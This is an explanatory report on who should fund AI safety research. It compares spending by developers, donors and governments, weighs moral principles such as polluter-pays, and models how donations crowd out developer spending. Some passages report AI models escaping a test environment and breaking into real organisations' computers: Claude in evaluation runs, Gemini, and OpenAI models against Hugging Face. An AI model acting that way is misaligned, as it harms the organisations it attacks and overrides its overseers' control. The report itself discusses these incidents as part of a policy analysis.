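# Who Should Pay for AI Safety Research: Developers' Duties and Philanthropic Funding

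## What AI safety research is and who pays for it now

AI safety research aims to find, understand and reduce the ways AI systems can cause serious harm. Some of it is theoretical, but most of it requires researchers' salaries and a good deal of compute (time on the specialised chips that train and run large models). Funding comes from the companies that build the systems, foundations and funds with ties to those companies, independent donors, and governments. The most important of the companies are the frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

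How the four should share the cost is debatable. Developers build the systems and earn money from them, but donors funded much of the field in its early years, and donations may cover costs that developers ought to pay themselves.

AI safety research includes checking test records for dangerous behaviour, such as a model breaking into a real organisation's computers, and someone must pay for that work. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs (individual attempts by a model at a test task) and determined that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic bore the cost because its own staff did the review. A charity could have hired outsiders to do it, or a government could have sent its own testers. The cost might have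 been similar, but different people would have learned the result first, which can matter. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Four kinds of work

Who should pay for AI safety research may depend on what the money buys, so this report divides the research into four working categories. The categories are the report's own, and developers and funders do not record their spending by them.

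**Hazard remediation** is finding and fixing the dangers of a developer's own product. Anthropic's search of its test records is an example. The developer has most of the control over these dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them.

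**Independent checking** covers tests, audits and investigations of a developer by outsiders. In autumn 2026 Anthropic invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic could have calculated the same number itself, but readers would have had to trust the company's own account.

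**Shared research** produces findings and methods that every developer can use, whoever paid for them. A typical example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. In November 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million to work on it.

**Public defences**, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, work outside the AI product to protect society from AI-enabled harm. Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) summarises an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described one. He argued that a model that can find security holes is dangerous in an attacker's hands, but that defenders can use the same model to find and repair holes in their own code. A hospital that does so is safer whichever company's model the attacker uses.

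Spending to fix one product may also fund research that other developers can use. Amodei points out that other companies can adopt a safety technique once its inventor publishes it. Whether anyone else benefits therefore depends on the decision to publish, which the developer usually makes alone.

### The payers and their latest figures

The most recent figures for developers are shares of compute, not sums of money. Anthropic gave two for a week in July 2026, reported in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI gave one in August, reported in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint gives the budgets of the British and American government institutes. The figures for donors and company funds are historical. They come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last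 updated in January 2024 that draws on the grantmakers' public databases.

| Payer | Latest amount | Who states it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: Anthropic | 6% of compute for AI research and development; 12% of compute for AI-driven research and development (July 2026) | Anthropic, in The Indian Express | Compute for safety in one sample week; no salaries, no money figure |
| Developers: OpenAI | About 20% extra compute (August 2026) | OpenAI, in Constantin | The overhead of a monitoring system, on the work it covers |
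| Company-linked foundations and funds | $10 million from the Frontier Model Forum and $10 million from OpenAI (both late 2023) | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | Sums announced for grants, not yearly spending |
| Independent donors | About $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | Grants for work on risks from advanced AI |
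| Governments: United Kingdom | About £66 million a year | Mint | The AI Security Institute's budget |
| Governments: United States | $10 million a year | Mint | The equivalent agency's budget |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its row already looks dated compared with newer funding channels such as the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and The Alignment Project, a British-led research fund that companies contribute to.

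Charity was probably the larger payer in the period the donor row covers. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the whole field's funding at about $9 million in 2017. For 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that four companies (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller Conjecture) together spent $32 million on their safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The two largest donors gave $76 million between them that year, more than twice as much. But the company figure is a guess that relies on other guesses, including team sizes that nobody had published (5 to 20 people at OpenAI and 10 to 40 at Anthropic). The survey calls the figure conservative, because companies probably spend far more on compute than the nonprofits it used as a model.

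Government budgets are easier to determine. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after release and employs more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, about three and a half times its annual budget of £66 million, so the money appears to cover several years. The Bloomberg column calls the institute the best-funded agency of its type in the world. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year.

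Those sums for overseeing the industry are small compared with what it spends. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, or about $49 million a day. The American agency's annual budget would cover roughly five hours of that bill.

### What developers say about their own spending

Anthropic has given percentages and staff numbers for its safety research but no sum of money. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks. The draft prospectus for its stock market listing gives no figure for safety research, though roughly 80 of its 261 pages of main text cover risk factors. In it, Anthropic tells investors that the returns on its safety investments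 are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. Other costs are itemized. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025.

According to a company blog post, in the sample week safety used 6 percent of the compute Anthropic gave to AI research and development, and 12 percent of the compute it gave to AI-driven research and development, where AI systems do much of the work.

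Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, which would make the 6 percent worth roughly $356 million. This assumes that one week in July was typical of the half-year, that the estimate covers the same compute as the blog post, and that an hour of chip time costs the same whatever runs on it. It also excludes salaries. If the result is right to within a factor of three, Anthropic's safety compute over six months exceeds the 2023 full-year figures for four companies and the two largest donors combined. That would mean developers have overtaken charity as payers, though not necessarily for all four kinds of work, because neither percentage separates repairs to Claude from research that a rival could use.

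On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move staff to safety work in the meantime. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers, to alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions), security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

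Anthropic loses something real in a transfer like this, but the loss is hard to see. The hundred people were already on the payroll and remain on it, and Anthropic gives up whatever they would otherwise have built. The same is true of the six weeks. Even the loss to shareholders is hard to see. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though a one-day move can have many causes.

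OpenAI's figure dates from after July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code and models. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it had shifted resources towards safety. It also began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. OpenAI therefore pays for the monitoring itself, at least for now, and the amount depends on how much of its work the system covers.

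### The promise of 20 percent

Three years earlier OpenAI had attached the same percentage to something quite different. In 2023 it announced that it would allocate 20 percent of its compute to a new "superalignment" team to study severe risks from AI. Less than a year later, according to Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, OpenAI disbanded the team and both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research. Haykel writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group that uses the episode to argue for a tax credit.

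Leike's complaint suggests that the team had fewer resources than it needed, but does not show how much it received. OpenAI could have handed the team's projects to other groups, so the end of the team does not prove that its work ended. But OpenAI had made its promise to that particular team, and once the team was gone, outsiders could no longer check whether the promise was being kept.

How OpenAI allocates compute helps to explain how a promise like this can slip. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers there apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company told the newspaper that those outside the core work on language models were often refused or given too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected that account and said that long-term, foundational research still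 took up most of OpenAI's compute and investment. Foundational research is a much wider category than safety, though, so the safety share remains unknown. Brockman calls allocating compute the hardest problem at OpenAI and says that he leaves the research decisions to Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fulfilling a pledge of 20 percent therefore depends on a long series of internal decisions that outsiders cannot see.

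The two figures also cover different kinds of work. The 2023 pledge was for research, some of which other developers might have used. The 2026 overhead is the running cost of monitoring OpenAI's own models, which is hazard remediation, so it should not be counted as late fulfilment of the pledge.

### Why there is no audited total

An auditor would first need to know what counts as AI safety research, and definitions differ widely. The tax credit that Haykel describes would cover eight areas of research, including alignment, security, data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* deliberately excludes fairness and privacy and counts only work on the risks of advanced AI. A developer's spending on a fairness team would therefore count as safety spending under the first definition but not the second.

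Some work also serves both safety and commercial ends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train it further. The survey lists this method among OpenAI's contributions to safety. The method also made chatbots more pleasant to use and easier to sell, so any split of its cost between safety and product would be arbitrary.

Compute raises the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving customers. Until a company sets a rule for dividing this cost, there is no account of its safety spending for outsiders to check.

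Counts of safety staff by team are no more reliable, because even whether a team exists can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Even if the headcounts were reliable, converting them into spending would require a multiplier. The 2023 estimate assumes that total expenses are about twice wages, a rule of thumb based on only two nonprofits. Expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. At the estimate's figure of $600,000 per Anthropic employee, the hundred people who moved in November 2026 would cost $60 million a year. That figure is three years old, and the chips these people use may cost more than their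 time. Pay also varies between employers, and some civil servants took a pay cut to join the British institute.

Compute is hard to convert into money because money doesn't always buy compute. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, so an hour of chips that it gives to safety costs the company the revenue from an hour of service, on top of the price of the chips. At OpenAI, a researcher can draw a full salary and still lack the credits to run an experiment. Adding that salary to a compute budget, as if the two were interchangeable, would overstate how much research got done. Percentages can also mislead, since a developer whose compute doubles in a year can cut the share for safety by a third and still give safety more compute than before.

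Donors publish their grants, but their figures overlap. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and research groups, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, so adding the two funders' totals counts that money twice. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Large multi-year grants also distort the totals for single years. For example, an $11 million grant to a university centre in 2021 was for five years of work. The survey's estimates for academic research range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on whose work it includes.

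Safety testing also takes time, which doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. Haykel cites reports that OpenAI hurried its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep its lead over competitors, and that an internal analysis after the launch found the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. A few more weeks of testing might have caught this for little extra money, but would have delayed the launch.

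An audited figure is still possible, and the tax credit would require one or something close to it. To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on the eight areas than it had the year before, publish the findings, and justify the claim to the Internal Revenue Service. Congress would first have to define what counts as safety research, and developers would then have good reason to include as much of their ordinary engineering as the tax inspectors allowed.

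## The moral case for making developers pay

Better accounts would show who paid for AI safety research, but not who should have paid. Philosophers and governments have argued over the same question about pollution for half a century and have proposed several rival principles. The cost of dealing with a hazard could fall on whoever causes it, whoever benefits from the activity behind it, or whoever can best afford it. A fourth principle, more common among lawyers, puts the cost on whoever knows most about the hazard and controls it. All four principles usually point to the developer, but for different reasons, and those reasons start to matter when a donor offers to pay instead.

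### Whoever causes the hazard

The polluter-pays principle began as a rule about prices in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972). A group of mostly wealthy countries agreed that polluters should pay for the measures public authorities choose to protect the environment, so that the price of polluting goods would include the cost of those measures. Governments repeated the idea more cautiously in Principle 16 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which the polluter should pay "in principle" and with due regard to the public interest, but neither document binds companies.

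A September 2026 column in The National applies the economics of externalities to AI. An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it. Factory smoke is a classic example, because the neighbours breathe the smoke while the factory keeps the profit. AI companies will likewise keep much of the gain from their systems while other people spend money dealing with fraud and cyberattacks. But anyone can see and measure smoke, and engineers can't always predict what a new model will be able to do.

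The philosopher Henry Shue gives the principle a moral basis in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999). Parents all over the world teach their children to clean up their own mess, and Shue finds two reasons for the rule. A child who has to clean up has an incentive to make less mess. It is also unfair to enjoy the benefits of making a mess while other people, who never agreed to it, bear the burdens. Shue concludes that those people may demand that the offender take on extra burdens at least equal to the advantage already gained.

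Shue considers the OECD's version weaker than his own because it only puts future costs into prices. Under the OECD's version, a developer would start paying for safety now, while under Shue's it might also owe something for the years when charity probably paid for most of the field. Back payment is hard to justify for the early years, though, because a developer whose models could do little may not have imposed much cost or risk on anyone.

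Developers could owe the cost of testing their models even though, as they may object, many of the harms people fear from AI have not happened and may never happen. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1989) applies similar reasoning to industrial accidents. The operator of a hazardous site pays for reasonable measures to prevent an accident before one occurs, such as safety improvements and emergency plans, and the authorities may also charge the operator for detailed inspections. A site counts as hazardous if it could cause enough danger to justify precautions outside its boundaries. The operator of a chemical plant can therefore be charged for inspections even if the plant never leaks, and the same grounds could justify charging a developer for testing a model that never hurts anyone.

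Making developers pay only after harm occurs would also let those who cause the most harm avoid paying for much of it. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), points out that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer long before everyone was compensated. After a larger catastrophe, there might be no working courts to order payment. For harms of that size, a developer can pay its share only in advance.

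How much a developer should pay in advance is much less clear. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, argues that the polluter-pays principle is incomplete without an account of what people are entitled to do. A country owes money for emitting more than its fair quota, so someone has to define the quota first. The OECD's texts describe such limits with words such as "reasonable" and "acceptable" and leave the details to national law. AI has no agreed allowance of risk from which to calculate what a developer owes.

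The principle is also harder to apply when many developers contribute to the same danger. Caney distinguishes a micro-version, which traces a particular harm to a particular polluter, from a macro-version, in which polluters as a group pay for the pollution they cause together, each in proportion to its contribution. The micro-version is enough when one company's model breaks into another company's computers, as happened several times in 2026, but it fails when attackers everywhere become more capable because half a dozen companies have released stronger models. Hazard remediation fits the micro-version, since each developer repairs its own product, while public defences need the macro-version and some measure of each developer's contribution. For the climate, contributions are fairly easy to measure in tonnes of carbon dioxide. For AI, a government could count compute, revenue or users,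 and each would divide the bill differently. The European Union avoided this kind of problem in its 2004 directive on environmental liability, which, as Caney notes, expressly rejects the macro-version.

A developer might also argue that it could not have known its work would cause harm. Shue replies that ignorance rules out punishment but not responsibility. He thinks it would be unfair to charge the owners of early coal-burning factories twice the damage they did, but fair to charge them for the damage itself. Caney disagrees. He finds it harsh to impose large costs on people who could not have foreseen the harm, and sees no reason why the objection to punishing them would not also apply to making them pay.

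Caney's argument is stronger when a capability surprises everyone, but today's developers can rarely use the excuse. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A particular model can still surprise them, but after signing that statement they can't claim that they had no reason to test it.

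### Benefit, wealth and control

The beneficiary-pays principle applies to investors directly, whereas the polluter-pays principle applies to them only through the company they own, because they don't train models. In Caney's formulation, if someone is better off because of a policy other people follow, and that policy has also contributed to harming third parties, then the person who benefits has a duty to stop following it or to help deal with the harm. He treats this as a different principle from polluter pays because it can place a burden on someone who did nothing to cause the problem.

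Caney also doubts that the beneficiary-pays principle works for historical emissions, because of a puzzle he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Without the Industrial Revolution, different people would have met and had different children, so nobody alive today would have existed to be worse off. The puzzle doesn't arise for AI investors, because a person who bought shares in a developer last year existed before the purchase and can compare her wealth with what it would have been otherwise. The principle is therefore easier to defend for AI investors than for the descendants of Victorian mill owners.

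Users benefit too, and a developer could argue that they should share the cost. Shue considers a similar argument from rich countries, that poor countries had also gained from industrialisation through new medicines and technologies. He replies that poor countries mostly had to buy these things, and many went into debt to do so. Someone who pays for a chatbot every month has also paid for the benefit. If safety work makes the chatbot more expensive to provide, the developer can raise the price, and users will then contribute in rough proportion to their use. The OECD wanted the same from polluters in 1972, and Weil expects AI customers to pay part of the cost of liability this way. A donor's grant instead keeps the cost of safety out of the price, so investors and users both get AI for less than it really costs.

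Under the ability-to-pay principle, the parties with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a shared task. In Shue's example, three parties have $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, and each must contribute a third. The richest pays $3,000 and lives comfortably on the rest. The poorest pays $300 and has $600 left, but needs $750 to survive. Shue therefore thinks the rate should rise with wealth.

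Under this principle, Google would owe much more than a university group with a few rented chips. But if the principle is applied alone, a billionaire with no connection to AI might owe as much as an equally rich company that built the system.

Developers without revenue are a harder case. Some release a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and modify the model, and they may earn nothing from it. Caney argues that a very poor country that pollutes should not have to pay while it is poor, but that if it later becomes rich, even for unrelated reasons, it should compensate the people it harmed. By the same reasoning, a small open-weight developer could owe nothing for shared research this year and a good deal after a large company buys it.

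However, a developer that earns nothing from a model isn't necessarily poor. Weil's example of an open-weight release is Llama 3.1, which came from Meta, a wealthy company. Lack of money is also a weaker excuse for skipping basic tests than for not contributing to shared research. Weil compares building frontier AI to keeping a tiger. A developer that can't afford basic tests shouldn't build frontier AI, just as someone who can't afford a fence shouldn't keep a tiger.

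The case for charging whoever knows and controls the hazard is mainly practical. Weil argues that frontier developers understand the capabilities and weaknesses of their systems far better than regulators do, and that they will make better use of this knowledge if they have to pay for the harm. The OECD's rules for industrial accidents usually make the operator, meaning whoever is in charge of the site, pay first for emergency measures, even if someone else caused the accident. The party liable for the accident then reimburses the operator.

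| Principle | Developer | Users | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever causes the hazard | Pays for its own models and a share of joint dangers | Pay if they misuse a model | Pay only through the company | Pays nothing |
| Whoever benefits | Pays from revenue | Pay through prices | Pay through lower returns | Pays a little, through taxes |
| Whoever can best afford it | Pays according to its wealth | Large firms pay more than individuals | Wealthy investors pay more | Wealthy taxpayers pay most |
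| Whoever knows and controls it | Pays for nearly everything inside the product | Pay to secure their own systems | Pay if they direct the company | Pays for defences that governments run |

All four principles imply that a large developer should pay to fix a hazard in its product. The developer made the hazard, profits from the product, can afford the repair and is usually the only party able to carry it out. Shue reached a similar result for climate change, where his three principles of fairness all implied that the wealthy industrialised states should bear the initial cost.

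Agreement that developers should pay weakens as the work moves further from their product. A developer causes the need for independent checking and can afford it, but the checking loses much of its value if the developer also controls it. Weil classes shared work such as alignment research as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay, and expects most developers to spend too little on it even if the law makes them pay for the harm they cause. A hospital has some responsibility for defending its computers because it controls them, though it did nothing to make an attacker's AI model more capable. For industrial accidents, the OECD accepts that general public budgets normally fund the authorities' own preventive work, but it lets governments charge hazardous sites a fee towards it.

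### A factory and its neighbour

All four principles concern who should bear a cost. Making sure the work gets done is a separate duty, but discussions of AI funding often confuse the two. A hypothetical case helps show the difference.

A factory stores solvent in tanks beside a stream, and a village downstream drinks the water. Monthly tests would cost £20,000 a year. No law requires them and the factory doesn't commission any, so a wealthy neighbour pays a laboratory to do them.

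The villagers are now much safer, because they will hear about a leak within weeks. The neighbour has had the testing done as well as the factory could have, perhaps better. But the factory has paid nothing. Its solvent sells at a price that leaves out the cost of testing, and after ten years the neighbour has spent £200,000 on the factory's hazard. Whether the factory would have bought the tests if the neighbour had held back depends on how companies respond to gifts, but the factory ought to have paid either way.

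If the laboratory finds solvent in the water, the neighbour can telephone the owner, warn the village or write to a newspaper, but can't walk into the factory and fix the tank. Similarly, a donor to AI safety can pay outsiders to test models they have access to, fund research into how models work, or buy better defences for hospitals, but can't retrain Claude or change its safeguards without Anthropic's help. Only the developer can make sure that hazard remediation gets done, whoever pays for it.

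The factory could also have a duty to pay for the tests without a duty to carry them out. The local council could order the tests, choose the laboratory and send the bill to the factory. The laboratory would not then depend on the factory for its next contract. The OECD's 1989 text allows for this arrangement when it lets authorities charge a site for detailed inspections.

### Why a donor might pay anyway

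People keep drinking the polluted water while others argue over who should pay. Caney writes that if those with the main duty to act on climate change fail to do so, it would be reckless to leave the duty unperformed, so others should step in. He borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who finds a child face down in a puddle. The passer-by didn't push the child in, but still has a duty to pull the child out.

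Even the OECD's 1989 text permits exceptions to the polluter-pays principle when strict safety measures need to be in place quickly, provided that any aid to the operator is limited and doesn't significantly distort trade.

The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) adds that a helper and the people in need can both complain that nobody should have to suffer for other people's moral failings, but the people in need stand to suffer far more. If the neighbour loses £20,000 and a village avoids poisoning, the unfairness to the neighbour is real but small.

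The neighbour is also free to spend the money this way. She takes nothing from the villagers and breaks no promise. Since she chose to pay, she can hardly complain that anyone forced her to pay an unfair share. Open Philanthropy was free in the same sense when it funded EleutherAI's interpretability research.

These are good reasons for the donor to act, and in an emergency they may be decisive, but they don't show that the factory owes nothing afterwards. Preventing harm matters more than sharing costs fairly when we can't do both. Usually we can, because the neighbour can pay the laboratory today and bill the factory next month. The two aims conflict only if asking for money would delay the work. For example, a developer might stop cooperating with outside researchers if one of them sent it a bill. A donor who feared that could reasonably wait a while before asking for the money.

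### Whether a gift settles the debt

Sometimes one person's payment settles another person's debt. If a friend pays your electricity bill, the electricity company can't charge you for it too. A developer might argue that a donor's grant works the same way, because the public wanted the research, the donor paid for it, and nobody is still owed money.

The comparison fails because your friend means to give the money to you, while the neighbour who pays for water tests means to protect the village. She might be annoyed if her £20,000 were treated as a gift to the factory's shareholders. A donor could choose to relieve a developer of a cost, but a grant meant to protect the public doesn't do so by itself.

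The electricity company also cares only about being paid, while the polluter-pays principle is partly about who bears the cost. Both of Shue's reasons depend on who bears it. A factory has no incentive to pollute less if someone else always pays for the tests, and it keeps its unfair advantage until it bears the cost itself. In 1974 the OECD advised governments against helping polluters with the cost of pollution control, whether through subsidies, tax advantages or other measures. The advice was about government aid, but a charity's grant that covers a developer's costs has much the same effect on the developer's books. If the donor can deduct the gift, other taxpayers also bear part of the cost.

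Shue also objects on grounds of respect. He argues that if one group could create problems and expect another to deal with them, the second group would in effect be servants of the first. This objection doesn't apply to a single gift, because the donor volunteers. It becomes more serious if developers come to rely on charity for work they would otherwise have to do, and plan their budgets around it.

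The political theorists Chiara Cordelli and Rob Reich both focus on donors' freedom to choose where their money goes. Cordelli's *Reparative Justice and the Moral Limits of Discretionary Philanthropy* (2016) argues that wealthy people who have gained from unjust institutions owe much of their giving as reparation, so they may not simply direct it to the causes they prefer. Reich's *Just Giving* (2018) treats large-scale philanthropy as private power that is accountable to very few people and that the American tax system subsidises.

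The neighbour who pays for the water tests may check for solvent and ignore lead because solvent interests her. She may also keep the results to herself, or lose interest and stop paying. Her gift can supply the same clean water as tests the factory pays for, but the villagers have no right to those tests and can only thank her or plead with her. If they have a claim of justice against the factory, they can demand tests from it and complain when it stops.

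This doesn't mean the neighbour should have kept her money. Reich himself defends foundations that fund the kind of long-term experiments companies and elected governments tend to neglect, and much shared AI research fits that description. No single developer clearly owed the world EleutherAI's interpretability research, so the grant for it didn't obviously relieve anyone of a duty. Weil also expects philanthropy to fill gaps in government support for alignment and safety research. The objection is much stronger when a charity pays for a developer to test its own product.

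### Taking up the slack

Developers might also let each other down. Suppose three companies of equal size each owe $3 million towards a $9 million shared research programme, and one refuses to pay. The other two must decide whether to cover its share.

*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) describes how far philosophers disagree about such cases. Singer and Peter Unger hold that we have stringent duties to do more when others do less, which suggests that each remaining company should pay $4.5 million. Liam Murphy thinks it unfair to ask anyone for more than they would owe if everyone complied. On his view, the two companies would pay only $3 million each, leaving the programme a third short of its funding.

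David Miller (2013) also denies that the others must cover the gap, but for a different reason. In *Taking up the slack*, he considers people who can avert a harm by acting together and can divide the responsibility fairly. In his view, when one of them defaults, the responsibility stays with the defaulter and doesn't pass to those who have done their part. So the other two companies don't have to cover the $3 million that the third still owes.

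Critics of this position accept that the third company is still responsible for its share, but they distinguish what the other two owe the public from what the three owe each other. If the missing third of the programme would have prevented a serious attack, the two may have to pay for it, even though it is unfair of the third company to make this necessary. That seems right when the danger is grave and the companies can afford the extra cost, as those that spend billions on compute could. It is less convincing when the missing work is merely useful, and Murphy and Miller then have a good argument for stopping at a fair share.

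Donors don't fit Miller's case very well. The three companies had a share of the cost from the beginning because each helped to create the hazard, whereas a foundation that has never trained a model may have had no share. Caney's account would still cover it, because he assigns the remaining burden to the most advantaged when polluters can't or won't pay. He also gives them a duty to build institutions that discourage future defaults. For a wealthy donor in AI, this second duty might mean paying for work on a levy or an inspection regime, so that next year's donors don't have to cover the same gap.

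On Miller's view, anyone who steps in also has a fairly strong claim to repayment. If the third company remained responsible, then whoever covered the $3 million paid that company's debt, and it ought to pay them back. The OECD's accident rules similarly have the liable party reimburse the operator who paid first. The moral claim doesn't depend on whether a court would enforce it for AI research.

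A donor has a weaker claim to repayment than a fellow developer, because nobody asked the donor to pay and the developer never agreed to the price. When a study helps every company, it may also be impossible to say which one owes the money. The donor can waive repayment, as the neighbour might waive her £200,000. The factory would then owe her nothing, but the villagers would still live beside a factory whose owners had learned that they could leave the tests to someone else.

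Donors could keep their claim to repayment by stating upfront that a grant is an advance to be repaid once developers contribute. The OECD regards a fund in which operators of hazardous sites pool some of the financial risks of accidents as consistent with the polluter-pays principle. A similar fund for AI could repay donors for urgent shared research without anyone having to prove which developer made the research necessary.

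## How a donation changes what a developer spends

A grant can add to a developer's safety work, or it can pay for work the developer would otherwise have funded itself. Economists call it crowding out when one payer spends less because another is paying. Whether this happens depends on why the developer was spending money on safety.

### Why a developer spends too little

Suppose a test costs $10 million and would prevent an expected $30 million of harm. The developer would bear $5 million of that harm, through lost customers and lawsuits, and other people would bear the remaining $25 million. A developer that cares only about profit won't pay for the test, even though the test would leave society $20 million better off.

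The developer will still spend some money on safety. A chatbot that gives customers dangerous advice is hard to sell, so some testing pays for itself. The developer stops spending when another dollar on safety would save it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save other people four dollars.

Another problem is that shared research helps rivals. A method might cost $10 million to develop and save each of four equal companies $4 million. Together they would save $16 million, but the company that paid for the method would save only $4 million. It could try to charge the others, but a method is easy to copy once explained. Sharing the method also means giving up any lead it provided.

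Competition also discourages safety work that takes time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much compute to put into making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. The labs finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Gan counts only the labs' own losses, so the labs themselves would be better off slowing down together.

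Gan divides the extra risk from racing into two parts, one caused by the contest for first place and the other by each lab ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. The contest accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk if full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would therefore still have a reason to hurry.

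More safety spending doesn't remove that reason either. In Gan's model, if every racing lab puts a quarter of its compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under the common slower pace. These figures describe an assumed scenario. The 75 percent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan tuned the model so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research.

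### A gift in numbers

A much simpler model shows what a donation does to a developer's budget. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers and no rivals. The developer spends x on safety and a donor spends d on the same kind of work, so total safety spending is x + d. H is the expected harm, which falls as the total rises, and λ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. The developer chooses x to make its own costs as small as possible:

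x + λH(x + d)

Let S = x + d be total safety spending, and let H(S) = 40,000/S be the expected harm, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Doubling safety spending therefore halves the expected harm. Let λ = 0.25, so the developer bears a quarter of the harm.

Without a gift, the developer spends until one more dollar saves it only one dollar. When total spending is S, an extra dollar reduces expected harm by 40,000/S² dollars, the slope of the harm curve. The developer saves a quarter of that, or 10,000/S², which equals one dollar when S = 100. Expected harm is then 400, of which the developer bears 100, so its total cost, including the 100 it spent, is 200.

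When all the harm is counted, the best level of spending for society is S = 200, where 40,000/S² equals one dollar. Spending and harm would then total 400, compared with 500 when the developer decides alone.

Now a donor gives 60. The developer still wants total spending of 100, because another dollar beyond that wouldn't pay for itself, so it spends 40. Total spending and expected harm don't change, but the developer's own cost falls from 200 to 140. Its shareholders therefore gain 60, the full amount of the gift.

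A gift of 150 is more than the total the developer wanted spent. Adding a dollar of its own would save the developer only 10,000/150², or 44 cents, so it spends nothing. The total rises to 150 and expected harm falls to about 267, but the first 100 of the gift only replaced the developer's money. The harm to everyone outside the company falls from 300 to 200, so the donor has spent 150 to reduce their harm by 100. The developer is 133 better off.

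If the developer had to bear all the harm (λ = 1), its calculation would match society's, and it would spend 200 without any gift.

| Case | Developer spends | Donor spends | Total | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Gift of 60 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 400 |
| Gift of 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 267 |
| Developer bears all the harm | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The table assumes that the developer knows about the gift before it sets its budget, that the donor's dollar buys exactly what the developer's dollar would have bought, and that λ stays the same whatever the donor does. These are strong assumptions, and most ways a gift can succeed involve breaking one of them.

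### Why the total can stay the same

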